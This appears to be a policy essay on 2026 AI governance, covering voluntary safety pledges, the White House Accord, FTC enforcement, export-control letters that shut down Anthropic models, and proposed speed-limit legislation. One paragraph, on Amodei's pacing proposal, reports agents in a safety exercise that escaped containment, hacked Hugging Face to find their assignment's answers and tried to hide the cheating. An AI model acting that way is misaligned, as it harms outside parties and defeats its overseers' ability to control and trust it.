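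That left R, the customers, recruits and goodwill Anthropic stood to lose by weakening the pledge. The February rewrite may have damaged trust, but customers did not leave. Quarterly revenue rose 45 percent between the second and third quarters, and in November the company listed its shares in a record-breaking debut. G has also grown. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and most of its cloud contracts are noncancelable, so during a long pause it would be paying for chips it could not fully use. He also reads the offering document as an admission that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

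The November steps pass the test easily because they require so little. Breaking a 14-day wait would gain Anthropic a few days of faster research and embarrass a chief executive who had just announced the wait. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares rose about 10 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them. A 90-day wait would be much harder for one company to keep, particularly if its rivals adopted none, and a promise that depends on rivals requires some way to check what they are doing. Embedded evaluators could do part of that checking if every leading developer let them in.

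## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies are rivals, and they all made the same safety promises. This addresses one complaint about company policies, that each binds only the company that adopts it.

Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos among several executives who came to the White House that day but did not sign. Both companies build their own models, so the accord doesn't cover every large American developer.

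The accord's title is a little misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," so the accord concerns today's frontier models and does not limit building anything smarter than people.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

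- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

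The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they were committed to the steps either way.

The outside audit was the biggest change for the administration. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the job because of their ideological leanings. The audit was a smaller change for the companies, since several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators.

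### "Almost like a constitution"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding." The comparison has some basis, since the accord places an auditor and a board committee over the people who run the models. But the accord is not entrenched. It has no amendment procedure and no rule about leaving, so a company could presumably withdraw just by announcing it.

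The companies knew their own safety practices and could see that the promises would require little of them, so they did not sign behind a veil of uncertainty either. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), complained that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor and no testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, which will probably want to be hired again the next year.

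The September text had no penalty, enforcer, deadline or duty to publish. Trump did promise to name an official to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, but its main job is to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days, by February 1, 2027.

The accord's most important omission may be a duty to publish audit results. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might never learn that a company had failed an audit. In the test q × P + R ≥ G, P is zero, and R depends on someone finding out about the failure.

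The companies do have something to lose from a visible breach, because it would weaken their argument that the accord makes a law unnecessary. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. But the threat of a law was not very strong in September. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

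### When a broken promise counts as deception

The main way to enforce a voluntary promise under American law is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it probably affects what they choose.

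If a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models but has never hired one, it has made a false statement of fact, and the FTC would have a strong case. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce. If a company's model breaks into someone else's server, the company can reply that its controls were robust and failed anyway. It could also point out that parts of the Accord describe what companies "should" do.

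Materiality looks easier to prove. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. That statement would weaken any later argument that customers did not care about the layers.

The FTC was already investigating two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer, before the accord existed, so it did not start as a way to enforce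 the accord.

The FTC's remedies are weak at first. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to stop, and such orders often last 20 years. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money in court. A company that breaks an order faces serious penalties of a little over $50,000 per violation, and one company can commit many violations.

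Facebook's case shows how long enforcement can take. The company settled an FTC case about its privacy promises, and the resulting order took effect in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue. The penalty was substantial, but it came seven years after the order, and a frontier model is obsolete within months.

Deception law also punishes a company only when its conduct doesn't match what it said. A company can avoid this by promising less, and one with careful lawyers will make vague promises from the start.

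The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. The official who would have to accuse a signatory of breaking the accord therefore also helps the president manage relations with the industry. The FTC can also drop its own orders, as it did in December 2025 when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing Trump's plan to promote AI.

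State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws and do not answer to the president. Democrats won that office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio, in the November 2026 elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). States may be more likely than the federal government to bring a case against a signatory.

### How companies kept earlier pledges

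One of the accord's two well-known predecessors was a set of eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to have outsiders test their models before release, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

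*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have excellent security and not talk about it. The researchers could grade only what they could see, and outsiders who want to know whether a company has kept its word face the same limit.

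Sixteen companies signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more joined later. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework defining when a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Twelve companies published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice from every rival would have scored only 52 percent. Most frameworks did not state clearly which capabilities would make the company pause development, although that was close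 to the main point of the Seoul promise.

The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had signed, so a company that scored 35 percent did not necessarily break two-thirds of its promises. Such a score does suggest that a deadline and a duty to publish are enough to get documents written, but not to make them good.

Even those duties had little force. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and published one weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting the commitments, and no penalty followed.

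| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Duty to publish | Yes, reports on models | Yes, a safety framework | No |
| Deadline in the text | None for most promises | February 2025 | None |
| Outside checks | Testing before release | Optional | Auditor or evaluator |
| Board oversight | No | No | Independent committee |
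| Penalty | None | None | None |

The 2026 accord adds a board committee and a standing audit, which make it stronger than its predecessors inside the company. Its commitments to the public are weaker, so anyone scoring compliance as Wang and colleagues did would have less evidence to use.

### Pledges with and without sanctions

Researchers have studied voluntary pledges with evolutionary game models. In these models, players follow different strategies, and strategies with higher payoffs spread because other players copy them. The models are useful here because they do not assume that anyone is honest.

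Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. If two developers both work carefully, each earns 3. If both cut corners, each earns 1. If only one cuts corners, that one earns 5 and the careful one earns 0. Developers may sign a pledge to be careful. An honest signer keeps the pledge if the other developer has also signed, and otherwise cuts corners. A fake signer cuts corners either way, then loses s as a sanction.

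If s is zero, faking gives a higher payoff than honesty against anyone who signs. A fake signer gets 5 instead of 3 against an honest signer, and 1 instead of 0 against another fake. Honest signers die out, and everybody ends up with 1, the same as if nobody had signed.

If the sanction s is 3, a fake signer earns only 2 against an honest one, so honesty spreads. The turning point is a sanction of 2, which equals the extra gain from cheating an honest partner. With a sanction of 1.5, the population settles into a mixture of honest and fake signers. If p is the share of honest signers, an honest signer earns 3p on average and a fake one earns 4p − 0.5. These are equal when p is one half, so half the signers are fake.

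Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues (2022) built a fuller model of a short race between AI developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They compared punishing all risky work with punishing only developers who break a voluntary safety pledge. Punishing all risky work sometimes did harm because it also discouraged risks worth taking. Voluntary pledges backed by sanctions led to good outcomes in every scenario they considered, whether other developers or an institution did the punishing.

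This supports voluntary agreements only if they carry a penalty, and the accord has none. The model also assumes a large population whose members copy one another's strategies, not six companies. It works only if somebody notices a breach, and unpublished audits make that less likely.

Punishment by fellow signatories could also violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring warns that even regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Agreeing to cut off a rival for breaking the accord would be much riskier, so the penalty probably has to come from a government.

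### What happened by December

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that federal officials met the six companies on December 3, 2026, and announced the first dates. By December 31 the companies were to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they were to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

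Two months after the signing, the accord had mainly produced a timetable. The timetable is still useful because a dated promise, such as having an auditor by January 1, is easier for journalists to check and for the FTC to call deceptive. The phrase "will aim" gives the companies some leeway on the board meeting.

Some signatories were doing more than the accord called for, such as Anthropic with its 14-day wait, but little of that was due to the accord. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before the signing.

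Congress could add the missing penalty but had not done so by December. In the week of the signing, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate often passes bills without a vote if no member objects, so a single senator can keep a bill from passing this way. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

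The elections five weeks later made legislation more likely. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill to make the accord's promises compulsory, ending Senate debate would take four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump might not veto the bill, since he and six industry leaders have already signed a document that allows for such legislation.

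## Presidential discretion: the 2026 limits on releasing models

Three months before the accord, the Trump administration used a letter from the commerce secretary to make one of the accord's future signatories take two models offline. Congress had no part in it. Nearly every federal limit aimed at frontier models since 2023 has likewise come through orders, letters and requests that officials can issue or drop without a vote.

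### Two orders and a repeal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He required any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. The order did not give the government the power to stop a release.

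Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, 448 days after it was issued. The James Madison Institute notes that the duty to share test results ended within hours of the start of the new term. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department also issued a rule requiring companies to get a license before sending the weights of the most advanced models abroad. The new administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, but according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, it left the rule in place and adopted a policy of not enforcing it. De Jasay had warned that rulers can get past a rule without amending it, and declining to enforce it is about the easiest way to do so.

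Trump signed his own order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together.

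The legal scholar J. Benton Heath, in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, cites press reports that officials first planned a 90-day period and shortened it to 30 days to calm the industry. He also notes that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and that the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access to the model.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer governs only how officials may read that section, so it does not limit Commerce's other powers. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Heath argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, in which case the disclaimer gave up no power.

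### Nineteen days in June

| Date (2026) | Action | Legal basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce's first letter to Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act, section 4817(b)(1); Export Administration Regulations, section 744.22(b) | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| June 25 | Axios reports a White House request to OpenAI | None cited | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 on June 26 for selected partners only |
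| June 26 | Commerce's second letter to Anthropic | The same as June 12 | Mythos 5 returns for a list of approved organizations |
| July 1 | Anthropic acts on Commerce's decision to lift the controls | The same as June 12 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 8 | Axios reports that OpenAI has a green light | None cited | OpenAI may release GPT-5.6 broadly |

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Within days of its release, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a way around them. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

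Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger was real. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed the company in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. The government did not publish its evidence,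 so outsiders can't settle the matter.

The letter's legal basis is easier to judge. Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) lets it tell a company that an export needs a license because military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might obtain it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says Lutnick stated this fear. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear had some factual basis, since the models were reportedly good at attacking computers.

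The letter stretched both powers. Commerce had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on somebody else's servers was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such use. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Belgians.

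Commerce regularly sends chipmakers private letters like this one, usually about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

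Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the second letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time." He lifted the controls at the end of June, though Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organizations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

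Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, those for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed without ever receiving a letter, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default."

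### Why lawyers call it licensing

Under a licensing system, a company must ask permission, an official can refuse it, and going ahead without it has serious consequences. By July this was roughly true for the most capable American models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a series of steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. The think tank is on the left, but some on the right agree. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation says in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had called the June order an involuntary preapproval system from the day Trump signed it.

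The White House disputes this. After CNBC reported in July that officials were now deciding which organizations could use new models, one of them replied that the government doesn't approve private releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That is right in a narrow sense, because OpenAI could have refused.

A hypothetical example shows why a company might choose to wait. Suppose a 30-day wait would cost a developer $300 million in lost sales. If it refuses to wait and Commerce later shuts the model down, it would lose $2 billion, because customers would have built products on the model. The developer does better by waiting whenever it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 15 percent. After June 12, a developer with a strong hacking model could easily have thought the chance was higher. But OpenAI had been working with the administration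 since before that date, so the threat may explain less of its behavior than critics suppose.

Unlike an ordinary license, the new system has no public criteria, deadlines, reasons for refusal or appeals process. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release it.

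### The case for keeping options open

There is a serious argument for letting officials decide case by case. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, a fast-moving technology favors a small body that can act quickly, because group decisions take too much time and effort. Congress, for example, could not have responded to a hacking risk in an evening.

Winter and Bullock give the fullest version in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that its military uses will eventually make some governance necessary. They also assume that competent institutions take a long time to build. If so, a government that waits until the dangers are obvious will have nobody ready to deal with them.

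Winter and Bullock reject leaving everything to the market, because companies under competitive pressure spend too little on safety. They also reject strict precautionary rules, which might drive development abroad and which require a government to know what to regulate before it understands the risk. They would have it prepare by:

- requiring developers to report on their models, and protecting employees who raise concerns
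- sharing information securely with allies
- building the capacity to test models before release
- setting voluntary standards for protecting model weights
- writing legal definitions that an agency can update faster than a legislature can.

The last of these matters because technical definitions quickly go out of date. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 could then be matched in 2026 with about 4 × 10²⁴, and a threshold fixed at the 2023 figure would not cover the newer model. Biden's order did let the Commerce Department update the threshold.

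Winter and Bullock say these steps would cost taxpayers money but impose negligible burdens on companies. That is believable for whistleblower protections but less so for pre-release testing, part of which they would consider making compulsory. More importantly, they say little about who would restrain the officials once the capacity exists.

Even so, the events of June support much of their argument. The government had plenty of power but little capacity, so it used a blunt tool. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, told Politico that a lack of preparation and expert staff had led to an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS.

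### Why a tax is not enough

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) explains why an economist's first instinct, to tax the harm and let companies decide, fails and what would work better.

Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or to a limited group of testers. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw. The system may harm its users, who pay less for it if they expect this, and it may harm everybody else. Left alone, the developer releases it whenever

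u − H ≥ E

where u is what the system is worth to a user, H is the harm users expect to themselves, and E is the outside harm that the developer expects to suffer itself. Two things go wrong. The developer ignores harm that falls on other people, and it is more optimistic than the public about how likely harm is.

Here is an invented example of the second problem. A system would bring $10 billion in benefits, all of which the developer can collect, but would do $100 billion in damage if it turned out to be dangerous. The regulator puts the chance of that at 20 percent, and the developer puts it at 5 percent.

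In the first case, the developer must pay for any damage after it occurs. It expects to pay $5 billion and releases the system, although the regulator expects a net loss of $10 billion. A penalty above $200 billion would deter it, but a developer who put the danger at 1 percent would still release the system if the penalty were under $1 trillion. To set the penalty, the regulator would have to know the developer's private estimate of the danger, which the developer has no reason to reveal.

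A charge before release, set at the $20 billion of damage the regulator expects, stops the release but distorts testing. Suppose a trial would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous but would itself do $9 billion in expected harm, and the regulator charges the developer that full amount. The regulator values the trial at $8 billion because it sees an 80 percent chance of a safe product worth $10 billion. The developer values it at $9.5 billion, so it pays the charge and runs a trial that society would be better off without.

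Guerreiro and colleagues therefore have the regulator make the decisions directly. It first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, often called a sandbox, and sets the number of testers. After the trial, it permits full release or orders the system withdrawn. It must observe how many people take part and what the trial reveals, but it does not need to know what the developer believes.

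A trial with more testers is more informative but exposes more people to harm. In the model, the chance of learning something useful is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of testers, κ is the number that guarantees it, and α sets how quickly the chance rises with m. If κ is one million and α is one half, 40,000 testers give a 20 percent chance and 250,000 give a 50 percent chance.

Britain's financial regulator set up a sandbox for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 others have copied it. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was broadly similar, in that a small group used the model for 12 days before it was approved. But nobody published how many people tested the model, what officials were looking for or what they found.

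The model rests on some strong assumptions. It treats the public's estimate of the risk as the correct standard, so an overly fearful regulator that blocked useful systems would count as a success. It assumes that harm from the first period can't continue after a system is withdrawn, which excludes systems whose weights are already on the internet. It also assumes that the regulator has no favorites.

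### Trusting the official

Economists have distrusted discretion at least since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Kydland and Prescott showed that an official who always picks the best action at the time can do worse than one bound by a rule, because people anticipate the official's choices. One of their examples is patents. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it looks attractive, but a government that does this will get fewer inventions.

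In the AI equivalent, officials want developers to report flaws in their models, but may be tempted to restrict a model once they know about a flaw. Developers who expect this will report less. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the same warning and recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what companies volunteer. Less reporting would badly weaken the sandbox, which works only if the regulator can see the results.

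Discretion also lets officials punish companies they dislike. Months before the June letter, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to stop the military from using its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court. Some observers suspected that the letter was also a punishment.

The evidence on motive is mixed. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, faced restrictions too, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos. But without public criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted for security reasons or out of a grudge. The think tank imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one.

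Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that an ill-defined power to sanction AI companies also endangers constitutionally protected speech. An official who can hold up a release could, for instance, ask for changes to what the model says about politics.

Favoritism can benefit companies as well. Heath thinks large developers may prefer private deals to a proper law, since they have access to the White House that smaller rivals lack. He notes that within a day of the June order, a law firm was advising clients to position themselves for "trusted-partner designation."

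In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for new AI regulation and said the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. On that view, the limits change with the person in office, as Biden's did.

Foreign customers already doubt American reliability. President Emmanuel Macron of France told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in June that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that customers can download the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere. Another government letter restricting American models would not affect the use of those Chinese models by customers who had switched.

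Courts offer limited help. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks, and most lawsuits take longer than that.

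### A threshold and a judge

After the November elections, Londoño proposed a narrower approach in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He wants the law to set a clear threshold for when the government may shut a model down, and officials to defend each shutdown before a judge. For the threshold, he quotes a draft bill from Anthropic that refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

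The public evidence for the June order was a few minor software flaws, which fall far short of that threshold. A judge applying it would probably have rejected the order unless Commerce had stronger unpublished evidence. The proposal is meant, roughly, to let courts block orders with so little support.

A threshold for the size of the harm does not settle how likely the harm must be, however. A 1 percent chance of a $50 billion disaster exceeds the threshold if only the size counts, but the expected loss is $500 million, half the threshold. Officials acting before a disaster will always be arguing about probabilities, and without a stated minimum probability, the judge would have to choose one. Advocates of discretion could fairly say that this moves the discretion to somebody who knows less about AI, though the judge would at least have to hear both sides and explain the decision in public.

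The Atlantic Council's proposal relies more on procedure. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The expiry date would not have affected the June controls, which lasted 19 days, but Commerce would have had to explain its decision to the committees that weekend.

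These proposals can accommodate much of what Winter and Bullock want. Congress could specify who decides, what they must show and who reviews the decision, and let an agency write and update the technical definitions. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the night of the shutdown, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

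A president who likes having a free hand has an obvious reason to veto such a law. But a president might accept limits on this power in return for a firmer legal basis for it. Commerce acted in June on legal grounds that a court might well reject, and a statute could give it firm authority over remote access to models. William III similarly accepted Parliament's limits partly because they came with money for his war.

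## Bills in Congress and Parliament: a speed limit and a ban

Commerce dropped its June controls on its own after 19 days. A statute is harder to undo. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would slow frontier development, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill with the same aim as theirs. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

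### From transparency to a speed limit

Amodei reached his proposal in stages. Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers for transparency, meaning that developers would publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei explained that he had worried about writing the wrong rules into law, a problem Anthropic had met in its own scaling policy. With a rigid list of requirements, he wrote, staff were likely to spend 95 percent of their compliance effort on items that mattered very little, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Such a list is much harder for a legislature to rewrite than for a company.

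By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and he proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Outside evaluators would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. According to The Decoder, it would require companies to issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them.

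The June essay proposed no limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei called for one in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors and because OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand agents escaped containment in that incident, during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating.

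Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk. He asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, democracies to agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours.

On November 30, in the essay that announced Anthropic's own delays, Amodei turned this into an outline for a law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists its five parts in some detail:

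1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for national-security risks. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit their supervisors.
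4. A speed limit. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. Pacing. An agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and block any model that reached a level without meeting them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The fifth part goes well beyond the June proposal. An airplane regulator grounds planes for failing their tests, not for being too fast.

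### What a 60- to 90-day wait would do

Amodei suggested starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use the new model to make future frontier models more capable. Its staff could still use older models. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report, mentions narrow exceptions for safety and alignment work. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod," the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

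Some invented numbers show how this control rod might behave. Suppose that building each new model takes 12 months of research at today's speed, and that each new model doubles the speed of research. Model A exists today, and the company builds B, C, D and E in turn. The table gives the month the company finishes each one.

| Model | No wait | 90-day wait | 180-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 |
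| C | 18 | 19.5 | 21 |
| D | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| E | 22.5 | 27 | 30 |

With a 90-day wait, model C takes longer because researchers work at the old speed for the first three months after B arrives. They finish a quarter of the work in that time and do the rest at double speed. Model E arrives four and a half months later than it would with no wait.

The gaps between models still shrink under the 90-day rule, from 7.5 months to 4.5 to 3. Once models that have completed the wait can build a successor in under 90 days, a fixed wait does little to stop the acceleration. In practice, research would not speed up this smoothly, because training runs need chips and time no matter who designs them. But the example supports a complaint from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who said the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically,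 according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The power to lengthen the wait therefore matters more than its starting length. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei's proposal to let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially at its own discretion. He names CAISSI, an AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for his fifth principle, and it would be the obvious candidate for this power too. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic. A president who disliked the speed limit could appoint officials who never extend the wait, without changing the statute.

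The wording would also need care. If the rule covers only "significantly" more capable models, a company could train a series of models that each fall just below the threshold. Four gains of 10 percent compound to 46 percent. Someone must also decide what counts as using a model to build the next one. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. A tool that finds bugs in a training run helps both safety and capability researchers, and the company would have an incentive to call it a safety tool. An embedded evaluator could probably catch the crudest abuses by checking which model produced which code.

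### The charge of regulatory capture

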